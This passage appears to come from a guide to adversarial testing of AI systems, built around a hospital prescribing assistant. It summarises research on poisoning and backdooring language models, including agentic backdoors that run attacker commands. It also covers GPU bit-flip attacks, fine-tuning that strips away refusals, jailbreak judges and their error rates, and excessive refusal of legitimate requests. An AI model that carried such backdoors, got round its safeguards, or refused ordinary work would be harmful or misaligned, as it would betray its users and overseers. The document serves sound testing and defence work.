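Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made attacks on large models seem impractical, because even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study by Souly and colleagues that counted poisoned documents instead.

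The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text. Each document consisted of the start of a normal text, then a trigger, then random words. A successfully poisoned model should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The researchers gave each model 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity is high when words are hard to predict from what came before, as in gibberish. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

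With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share. "Near-constant" is still a rough description, because the researchers tried only three document counts, and with 250 documents the effect appeared latest and was weakest in the smallest model.

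Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller experiment on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They planted a backdoor that made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. For the hospital, a rule such as "no more than 1% of the pharmacy decisions may come from unchecked sources" therefore gives little protection, because it would let in 1,000 unchecked decisions out of 100,000.

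The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

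In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested some of this a year later. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on text poisoned to make them run a command of the attacker's choosing, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. In the largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the text was enough for the backdoor to survive. When the trigger was something that occurs naturally in ordinary requests, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

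The largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one. They almost never ran the command without the trigger, so ordinary tests would not have exposed them. Testing the raw model with the trigger would also have missed most of the problem, because the backdoor became effective only after the first stage of further training taught the model the format of an agent's conversations. For this reason, testers should check the finished system.

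Harmful actions seem to need far more poisoned text than gibberish does. The 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare trigger, the agent ran the command for just 1.4% of prompts. Both that figure and the 0.8% from a run with 20 times as many documents are very uncertain, because each comes from a single training run. The finding that 250 documents are enough may not hold for every kind of backdoor. Success also rose with model size in these tests, so much larger models may be even more vulnerable, though nobody has tested them this way.

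### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also change a model's weights after training. Han and colleagues did this to plant false medical claims, and a much cruder change can ruin a model completely.

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge. If a program reads the neighbouring rows of memory quickly enough, some of this charge can leak and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, the type of processor that runs most AI models. They caused eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000 and used some of them to attack five image classifiers. A single flip reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.1%.

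One bit can do this because of how computers store numbers. The models used a 16-bit format in which five bits form an exponent, like the power of ten in scientific notation but with a base of two. Changing the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, so its effect far exceeds that of the other weights.

Most bits matter far less. Flipping one outside the exponent lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The published results are the worst of 50 attempts per model, in which the researchers moved the model in memory so that the flip would hit different weights. About eight attempts were enough for the most harmful flips. The attacker had to share the graphics card with the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off. Two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080, showed no flips.

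Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, overcame error correction, which repairs single flipped bits and which NVIDIA had recommended as a defence. Their method causes thousands of times as many flips as the first one, so two or three sometimes fall close together, which is more than error correction can repair. On an A6000 with error correction on, they caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one crashed the card. They also used such errors to gain control of the system. These attacks did not target a model's accuracy, but someone who controls the system can replace the model.

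The hospital's testers can find out whether they would notice a flipped bit without attacking any hardware. They can change single bits in a copy of the weights, load it and see which checks detect the change. Comparing the model file with a stored fingerprint will detect a change on disk but not one in memory. To detect changes in memory, the software can regularly ask the running model a few questions with known answers. This would quickly expose a ruined model but could miss a subtler change that affects only certain patients.

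### Fine-tuning as a test of safeguards

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model or train it to refuse certain requests. These safeguards may change only the model's usual answers and leave the underlying ability intact. Briefly fine-tuning the model and testing it again often reveals this, even where asking more questions may not.

Che and colleagues took a language model that correctly answered 70% of questions on hazardous biology and applied eight methods for removing this knowledge. The best versions scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Five kinds of attack through the input raised scores to 39% at most. But when the researchers altered the model itself, seven of the eight versions recovered to between 57% and 71%, some after no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning.

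The eighth version stayed at 36%, but it scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, against 0.78 for the original model, so the method seems to have damaged the model as a whole. Testers also have to measure general ability, or they will mistake this kind of damage for safety.

A high score after fine-tuning could also mean that the model learned the material from the fine-tuning itself. This is unlikely after only a few steps, but a tester can check by applying the same fine-tuning to a similar model that never had the knowledge. If that model doesn't improve, the first one must have already had the knowledge.

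Che and colleagues argue that testing a model by tampering with its weights is useful even if the model is closed and customers cannot change them, because the results help predict attacks through the input. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they may miss the model's worst behaviour. In the experiments, fine-tuning usually recovered more knowledge than the best input attack did, so it gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered input attack might achieve. This pattern comes only from the models they tested, and an unusual input attack could still do better than fine-tuning.

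Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) standardised this kind of test for refusals in *TamperBench*. They applied nine types of tampering to 21 open models and tried 40 settings for each combination. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. They counted only settings that reduced a model's general knowledge score by no more than 10%, because a badly damaged model may agree to everything without being able to help. All 21 models, including five with special defences against attack, had a worst score above 0.74.

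This is strong evidence that refusals will not stop a determined user of a downloadable model. Hossain and colleagues warn that users who mean no harm can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. The hospital should therefore test the version it fine-tuned rather than rely on the supplier's results for the original.

### When a substitute model is good enough

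A tester without access to a model's weights can use an attack computed on a similar model. Goodfellow and colleagues measured how well this works on two networks that classify handwritten digits, one of them adversarially trained. The table gives the error rates under the one-step attack.

| Target | Attack calculated on the target itself | Attack calculated on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.4% | 40.9% |
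| Adversarially trained network | 17.9% | 19.6% |

Against the ordinary network, the borrowed attack found fewer than half as many failures as the direct one. Against the trained network, it found slightly more, which shows that the direct one-step attack was not the strongest available. Direct attacks also missed failures in Stable Neural ODE, whose RobustBench score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% partly because of attacks calculated on the network it was built from. Testers who have the weights should therefore try a few borrowed attacks too.

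If a borrowed attack works, the tester has seen the target fail, and it doesn't matter where the attack came from. If it doesn't work, the substitute may simply have been too different. For the other tests, the value of a substitute depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Test | Access needed | Use of a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Weights and design of the model | Good for finding failures, poor for ruling them out |
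| Attack by random changes | Scores for each possible answer, and many queries | Unnecessary |
| Certification | Weights and design of the model | None, because the proof covers only the network analysed |
| Backdoor trial | Training data and the means to train | A smaller model saves money, but success rates may differ |
| Bit flips | A copy of the weights, or the hardware itself | Only for practising the checks |
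| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service from the supplier | None, because another model has different safeguards |

The hospital has the weights and its own training data, so it can run every test in the table except certification, which is not feasible for a model of that size. It can poison only its own fine-tuning data because it cannot access the text the supplier trained the model on. A hospital that rents a closed model over the internet could use only borrowed attacks and, if the service reports scores, random changes. It would have to ask the supplier for the results of the other tests, including how many settings the supplier tried.

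## Scoring the results

The hospital's query plan can produce up to 5,400 replies. To calculate a failure rate from them, the testers have to decide which replies are failures and how to count a case in which one of twenty attacks succeeded.

### Exact checks, people and models

A judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a reply is a failure. The most dependable judge is a program that checks for specific evidence of failure, such as a message in a simulated mailbox or the invented dose limit from the hospital's forged leaflets. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same reply.

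Most failures leave no such trace, and crude scoring rules can be badly wrong. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful if the response did not open with a stock refusal. That rule counts evasive and useless answers as successes, and it can also miss real ones. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak for which a judge of this kind found no successes on any model, while another judge found success rates as high as 43%.

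People can apply a written criterion to free text, and testers usually check other judges against their labels. But people disagree too, and the raw percentage of agreement makes them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two pharmacists each label 10% of the replies as failures and agree on 90% of all replies. Two people who labelled at random at that rate would already agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

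κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Reviewers tend to agree more on whether a response breaks the rules than on why. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability score was 0.88 for whether a response broke the rules, but only 0.54 for whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for how much practical help it gave. A single reviewer labelled the other 819 responses, so the consistency of those labels is unknown.

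Raters who lack expertise can also agree and still be wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that non-experts have trouble telling whether bomb instructions would work. Two laypeople could agree that a fatal dose looks fine, so the hospital uses pharmacists.

Having pharmacists read every reply from an automated loop is too expensive, so testers often use a language model as the judge. Mu compared six automated judges on two sets of responses that people had labelled. Five of the six used the same model, so the differences between those five came mostly from their methods. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second.

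The judge from JailbreakBench, a public test set, gives one overall verdict. It agreed with people on 85.5% of the 330 responses in the second set. A judge that called every attack a failure would have scored 78%, because only 73 of the responses were successful attacks. About 35% of the attacks that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successful had failed.

JADES may have had an advantage on the first of the two sets, which its developers also built, but it won on the other set as well. The hospital can copy its method by asking the judge several narrow questions: whether the reply approves the drug, whether it advises against it, and whether it attaches a condition that the record already settles. A program can then apply the failure criterion to the answers.

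### How model judges go wrong

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight model judges each label the same 900 responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance, which many studies would report as the attack success rate, ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across judges.

The three lowest figures came from small models with 8 or 9 billion weights, which labelled most of the compliant responses as evasions. This is probably because many of the attacks asked for harmful content in the form of a story or a historical account, and the judges' instructions listed fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion. The small models seem to have classified the responses by their style and overlooked the content.

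Overall agreement would not have revealed that the small judges were missing compliance. On a second set of 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B found no compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of them. Gemini had labelled 71.6% of that set as refusals, and plain refusals are easy to recognise. The reference labels also came from a model, but volunteers who labelled a small sample found more compliance than Gemini did, so the small judges probably missed even more than this comparison shows.

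As a free check, Bin Safi recommends printing how often the judge used each label. If the judge labels 180 responses as evasions and none as compliance, somebody should read the evasions. The small judges had to answer with a single word and might do better if they could reason first.

Other judges make the opposite mistake. *SARSteer* (2025) compares a model judge with people on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and continued with harmless text on the same subject, such as advice on prevention. The hospital's judge could make this mistake with a reply that advises against a drug and then explains which patients can take it.

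*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels for responses to several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, common safety judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The researchers had people label only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the figures measure accuracy on hard cases, not over a whole test. They are still worrying because an attack success rate is the share of responses that a judge flags.

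Adding more judges is not a reliable remedy. For some kinds of request, the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

The judge also has to be independent of the system and the attack. Rando and colleagues point out that a system that blocks everything its judge would flag gets a perfect score by definition. In an automated loop, an attacking model that learns from the judge's verdicts may elicit harmless replies that the judge mistakenly flags. The hospital can avoid this by using one judge to guide the attacks and another to score the results.

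### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a model judge, testers need to know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe a careful way to find out:

1. They drew 600 responses from four models. For the two models that attacks often broke, they balanced the sample between responses that the judge had flagged and responses that it had not. For the two more resistant models, they sampled at random.
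2. People labelled the responses under written criteria. A success had to give specific, usable help with the attacker's original goal, whatever disclaimers came with it.
3. Two people labelled a fifth of the sample independently, with a κ of 0.80.
4. The team looked again at every response on which the judge and the human label disagreed, in a blind second round, and settled on a final label.
5. They calculated the error rates for the whole sample and for each model and subject.

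The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. It missed 33% in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity, so comparing those subjects without a correction would be unfair. The fourth step also makes the judge look slightly more accurate than it is. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the measured agreement but never lower it, because mistakes that the person and the judge share stay hidden. Rereading some of the agreements would help find them.

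Judges differ greatly in their errors:

| Judge | Responses with human labels | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | 859 | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| Timm and colleagues | 600 | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 13.7% | 1.6% |

The samples differ in difficulty, so this is not a ranking. Part of the contrast is deliberate. Maple and colleagues tuned their judge to miss few violations and accepted more false flags as a result. Timm and colleagues count a success only if the response passes three scores, which reduces false flags but misses more violations.

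A balanced sample makes sense because flagged responses are usually rare, but the tester has to scale the results back up. Suppose the hospital's loop produces 4,000 replies and the judge flags 240. Pharmacists read 100 flagged replies and 100 others:

| | All replies | Read by pharmacists | Real failures among those read | Estimated real failures in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 100 | 60 | 144 |
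| Not flagged | 3,760 | 100 | 1 | 38 |
| Total | 4,000 | 200 | 61 | 182 |

Among the replies that the pharmacists read, the judge caught 60 of 61 failures, or 98%. Over all 4,000 replies, it caught about 144 of 182, or 79%. It wrongly flagged 29% of the correct replies in the sample, but 2.5% overall. The estimate of 38 missed failures is based on a single reply, so the pharmacists should spend their next hour reading replies that the judge did not flag.

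### From verdicts to a rate

The attack success rate counts the goals the tester reached under a given threat model, not the attempts that succeeded, so Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading.

Suppose the hospital makes one attempt at each of its 200 goals and the judge counts 12 successes. The attack success rate is 6%. (The hospital would publish safe and unsafe prescriptions separately, but one figure keeps the arithmetic short.) A different 200 cases of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval shows how different. Timm and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which suits small rates:

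[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With an observed rate *p* of 0.06, *n* = 200 goals and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. If the hospital repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for a biased judge or for cases unlike those on the ward.

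A result of zero failures needs an interval too. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none in 300 trials therefore only shows that the rate is probably below about 1%. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

That limit assumes independent trials. Twenty attempts at each of 15 cases also make 300 trials, but if every attempt at a case gives the same result, only 15 of them are independent and the limit is about 18%.

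### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the true probability of success is α, the expected result of the test has two parts. Real successes make up a share α of the goals, and the judge flags a share TPR of those. The remaining 1 − α are unsuccessful attacks, and the judge wrongly flags a share FPR of those. Adding the two gives

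expected rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Attacks succeed on exactly half of the goals for each system, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet on average it reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second:

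- First system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60
- Second system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with real models, a jailbreak study in which the choice of judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

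Solving the formula for α gives a correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the hospital's judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the corrected estimate is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or about 1.2%. That is two or three real failures in 200 cases, so most of the 12 flagged replies were probably fine.

The corrected figure is lower but no more certain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that also allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the hospital measured its judge on 100 real failures and 100 correct replies, the interval runs from 0 to about 7.6%. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about the FPR. The judge wrongly flagged 5 of the 100 correct replies, but its true FPR could easily be 3%, which would raise the corrected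 estimate to 3.4%, or 8%, which would push the estimate below zero.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the formula works only if the TPR is higher than the FPR. The formula also becomes unreliable as the two rates approach each other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying it indiscriminately because its variance grows with the inverse square of the judge's quality. Halving the gap between the rates roughly doubles the margin of error.

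The labelled sample can contain a different share of failures than the test, but the correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both. The MLCommons results don't meet this condition. A judge with an FPR of 37.9% and a TPR of 83.6% should flag at least 37.9% of responses, even from a system that never breaks a rule. In the benchmark, it flagged only 18.65% of the responses to attacks, so the correction would give an impossible negative rate. The judge's FPR must have been far lower on the benchmark than on the labelled sample, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the result.

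For a test of 200 cases, the hospital's pharmacists can read all 12 flagged replies and as many of the other 188 as they have time for, which is better than using any formula.

### How many tries count

A goal with a small chance of success on each try becomes very likely to succeed over many tries. If the chance is *p* and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

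1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries succeed at least once 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticized a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method reached 89% of its goals on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for an established one. The new method sampled eight responses per goal under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a goal counted as reached if the best response succeeded. The established method got only one response per goal. The extra tries alone might explain the gap, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

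Chouldechova and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, sending each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best jailbreak reached 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point difference may not be meaningful. The model is old, but any new attack still needs to be compared with repeated sampling of the unmodified requests.

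More tries do not always help, however. Suppose the hospital's 6% is the true rate for a single try, and it now makes 20 tries at each goal. The result depends on how the 6% is spread over the cases:

| Counting rule | The same 12 cases always fail | Every case has a 6% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tries that succeed | 6% | 6% |
| Goals reached on the first try | 6% | 6% |
| Goals reached at least once in 20 tries | 6% | 71% |
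| Goals reached in at least half of the tries | 6% | 0% |

In the first situation, the hospital has 12 specific cases to investigate. In the second, almost any unsafe prescription might get through if the doctor asks often enough. Testers cannot tell the two apart from a single try per case, so they should record the result of every try, grouped by goal.

Temperature can move a model from something like the first situation towards the second. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings of Llama 2, the success rate for a single try stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate for 49 tries rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

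Saved tries also make it possible to compare tests with different budgets. If *c* of *n* tries at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* tries includes a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries from *n*. A goal with 2 successes in 20 tries would have succeeded within 5 tries about 45% of the time. Averaging this over all goals gives a fair figure for a budget of 5. The method does not work for an attacking model that learns from each reply, because its tries are not interchangeable.

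Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 20 harmless replies 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The hospital could then report an attack success rate of 64% for an assistant that never failed. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after adjustment for the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal before counting it as achieved. It is even safer to have a person confirm one of them.

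### Severity

A success rate counts all failures equally, whether the system misses a rash or a cardiac arrest, so some testers also grade each response. Maple and colleagues give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for accepting the harmful behaviour and one for providing practical help. For most subjects, a 2 on either scale is a violation, so a response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it still counts as one.

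*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a single scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The scale measures willingness, not accuracy, so malicious code that would never run could still get a 5. This is reasonable for testing whether a model refuses, but it would be useless to the hospital, where the danger depends on whether the advice is right.

The harm in a response can also depend on who asked for it. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain how their company, Scale AI, scores tests in which people try to get a model to help with a cyberattack. Graders first score the request without seeing the response, because the same request looks more malicious after a dangerous answer than after a harmless one. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to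 do. A user who gets working code only has to find a target, but one who gets an explanation has to write the code as well.

The two scores together determine whether a finding is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). A working scanner for security holes is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so they score three harmless-looking answers that add up to a working tool as they would the tool itself.

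In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 prompts written by people. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave violating responses to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. A model judge decided which responses were violations, and its false flags could account for much of a rate below 1%. Such a rate means at most about 18 flagged responses, which experts could read in a day.

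Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments, so it benefits if readers think they need the testing. Its scoring method can still be judged on its merits, and separating the request from the response is a good idea.

The hospital's pharmacists can do something similar. Before the test, they grade each unsafe prescription by the harm it would do if the doctor went ahead, for instance as minor, serious or life-threatening. They then grade each reply by how firmly it approves the drug. The most useful results to publish are the number of failures and the number of cases tested at each level of harm. Averaging the grades would be a mistake, because somebody would have to decide how many minor harms equal one life-threatening harm.

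### Refusing legitimate requests

Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe", and their results suggest that excessive refusal is a practical problem. Across eight models, the share of violating responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks, but it fell for three of the models. Those three may have resisted the attacks, failed to understand them, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, and the judge may have misclassified some of the answers. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A tester could check for indiscriminate refusal by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak wording and counting the refusals.

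Refusals are especially harmful in cybersecurity, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Oathout and colleagues give the example of a port scanner, which both use to find open ports on a network. They count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. To find such refusals, they write four versions of one topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

Even a small rate of false refusals affects many people when attackers are rare. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and a filter refuses 2% of legitimate requests, it refuses about 20 honest users for every attacker who uses the system.

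Testers should judge refusals by their content too. A reply may apologise and then answer the question properly, or cheerfully agree to help and then say nothing useful. For the hospital, testers should count both false alarms and missing verdicts on safe prescriptions. Scoring the same cases before and after adding a safeguard shows how many more of these errors it causes.

Suppose a stricter version of the assistant misses 3 dangers in 100 unsafe prescriptions instead of 6, but raises false alarms on 20 of 100 safe ones instead of 4. In the test, that looks like a loss of 16 to gain 3. On a ward where 2% of prescriptions are unsafe, it looks much worse:

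| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Old version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers (of 20 unsafe) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| False alarms (of 980 safe) | 39 | 196 |

Doctors would get about 260 extra false alarms for each additional danger the assistant caught. They might accept that for a drug that can kill, but probably not for most other drugs.

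## Checking that the test is strong enough

Suppose the hospital's attacking model gets the assistant to approve an unsafe prescription in only 2 of 100 cases. The assistant may be hard to mislead, or the attacking model may be bad at misleading it. A confidence interval doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it accounts for how the result might vary with a different sample of cases, but not with a better attacker.

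Running more random trials doesn't fix a weak test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches in the right direction may find one quickly.

Their paper contains a checklist for researchers who test defences, meaning filters, special training or anything else intended to make attacks fail. It deals mainly with image classifiers, but four of the checks suit almost any provocation test. They appear here roughly in order from least to most demanding.

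### Raising the budget

An attacker with more attempts, more computing time or a larger permitted change can do everything a more limited attacker can. Apart from random variation, the success rate should therefore never fall as any of these increases, and if it does, something is wrong with the attack.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) examines AI-Guardian, a published defence for image classifiers. In its developers' results for handwritten digits, a standard attack succeeded 20% of the time when it could change each pixel by up to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, but less than 10% of the time with a limit of 1.0. A limit of 1.0 lets the attacker turn any picture into any other, so the attack should have succeeded every time. A later attack with a limit of only 0.25 reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

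Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack's success rate still rises. The hospital can do the same by doubling the number of messages. The table shows three possible results, each given as the number of unsafe prescriptions out of 100 that the assistant approves.

| Messages allowed per case | Still rising | Levelled off | Flat from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
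| 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| 40 | 19 | 11 | 2 |

The first two attacks both succeed in 11 cases within 20 messages. If the success rate is still rising at that point, 11% may be right for a doctor who gives up after 20 messages, but a more patient doctor would succeed more often. If the rate has levelled off, more messages of the same kind won't help, though a different attack might. The flat result is the most suspicious, because the attacking model may be repeating itself and the two successes may be cases that the assistant gets wrong even without an attack.

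How the tester uses the budget matters too. VentureBeat reports that when the company Promptfoo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations with several turns.

The tester can also remove the limit for a few cases to check that the attack works. In the hospital example, the tester would let the attacking model report a new, normal kidney result. The test's rules normally forbid such claims because they make approval reasonable. If the assistant still never approves, the software may not be passing on the doctor's messages, or the assistant may refuse everything. In either case, the low success rate doesn't show that the assistant is hard to deceive.

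### Attacking an undefended copy

Next, the tester runs the same attack on a copy of the system without the defence. Suppose the hospital adds a filter to the doctor's question box, and the attack then succeeds in 3 of 100 cases. If it succeeded in 60 cases without the filter, the filter stops most of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If it succeeded in only 4, the attack was too weak to test the filter.

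The copy should keep every part that isn't meant for security, because these parts can make an attack fail by accident. For example, software that shortens long messages might cut off the end of each attack. The system would then seem to resist the attacks until an attacker wrote shorter messages.

Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on a system known to be weak, or one the tester has deliberately weakened. If a defence relies partly on randomness, for instance by altering each input at random, the tester can fix the random choice and attack again. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.

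### Comparing levels of access

Someone with full access to a model can also do whatever an outsider can, so white-box attacks should find at least as many failures as black-box ones. Testers need to compare the results case by case, because a white-box attack can have the higher total and still miss failures that a black-box attack found. Suppose the hospital's testers alter the pixels of scanned letters, and calculated changes succeed in 12 cases while random changes succeed in 9. If the calculated attack missed 5 of those 9, it needs improvement, and the assistant has failed in 17 cases in total.

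The check is less informative for text. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable, so if a pharmacist outperforms such an attack, it is probably because the attack is weak rather than because the defence is unusual.

### Attacking the particular defence

The last check is whether anyone has tried to defeat this particular defence. A new defence may stop the standard attacks that worked on earlier systems, but an attacker who knows how it works could still get around it. In the agent-hijacking evaluation, for example, attacks written for one model worked far more often than known attacks.

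Security engineers assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret, such as a password, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by using the system. The hospital assistant's hidden instructions don't qualify as such a secret if a doctor can get the assistant to repeat them.

The tester studies the defence's design and code, lists reasons why it might still fail, tries each one and records the attempts that didn't work. To test the hospital's document filter, a pharmacist could compare the leaflets it removed with those it let through, and use the differences to write new forgeries. A company can also invite outsiders to do this. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports a one-week bug bounty that paid people for the prompt injection weaknesses they found.

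Passing all four checks doesn't prove that a test was strong. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it without thinking about the specific defence being tested.

### Image classifiers with hidden gradients

Researchers adopted these checks after a series of defences turned out to be weaker than their tests had suggested. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness or an operation that has no gradient. Images that fool the network still exist within the limit, but gradient attacks no longer find them, so the network looks robust.

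In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Attacks adapted to those seven defeated six completely, leaving them with accuracies between 0% and 9%, and one partly, leaving it with 55%.

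One of the two defences without hidden gradients used adversarial training and kept an accuracy of 47%. Its developers had already checked for all five signs of hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues list. Three are failures of the checks above: a larger limit doesn't help the attack, an unlimited attack doesn't always succeed, and black-box attacks beat white-box ones. The other two are a one-step attack beating one with many small steps, and random changes finding failures that the calculated attack misses.

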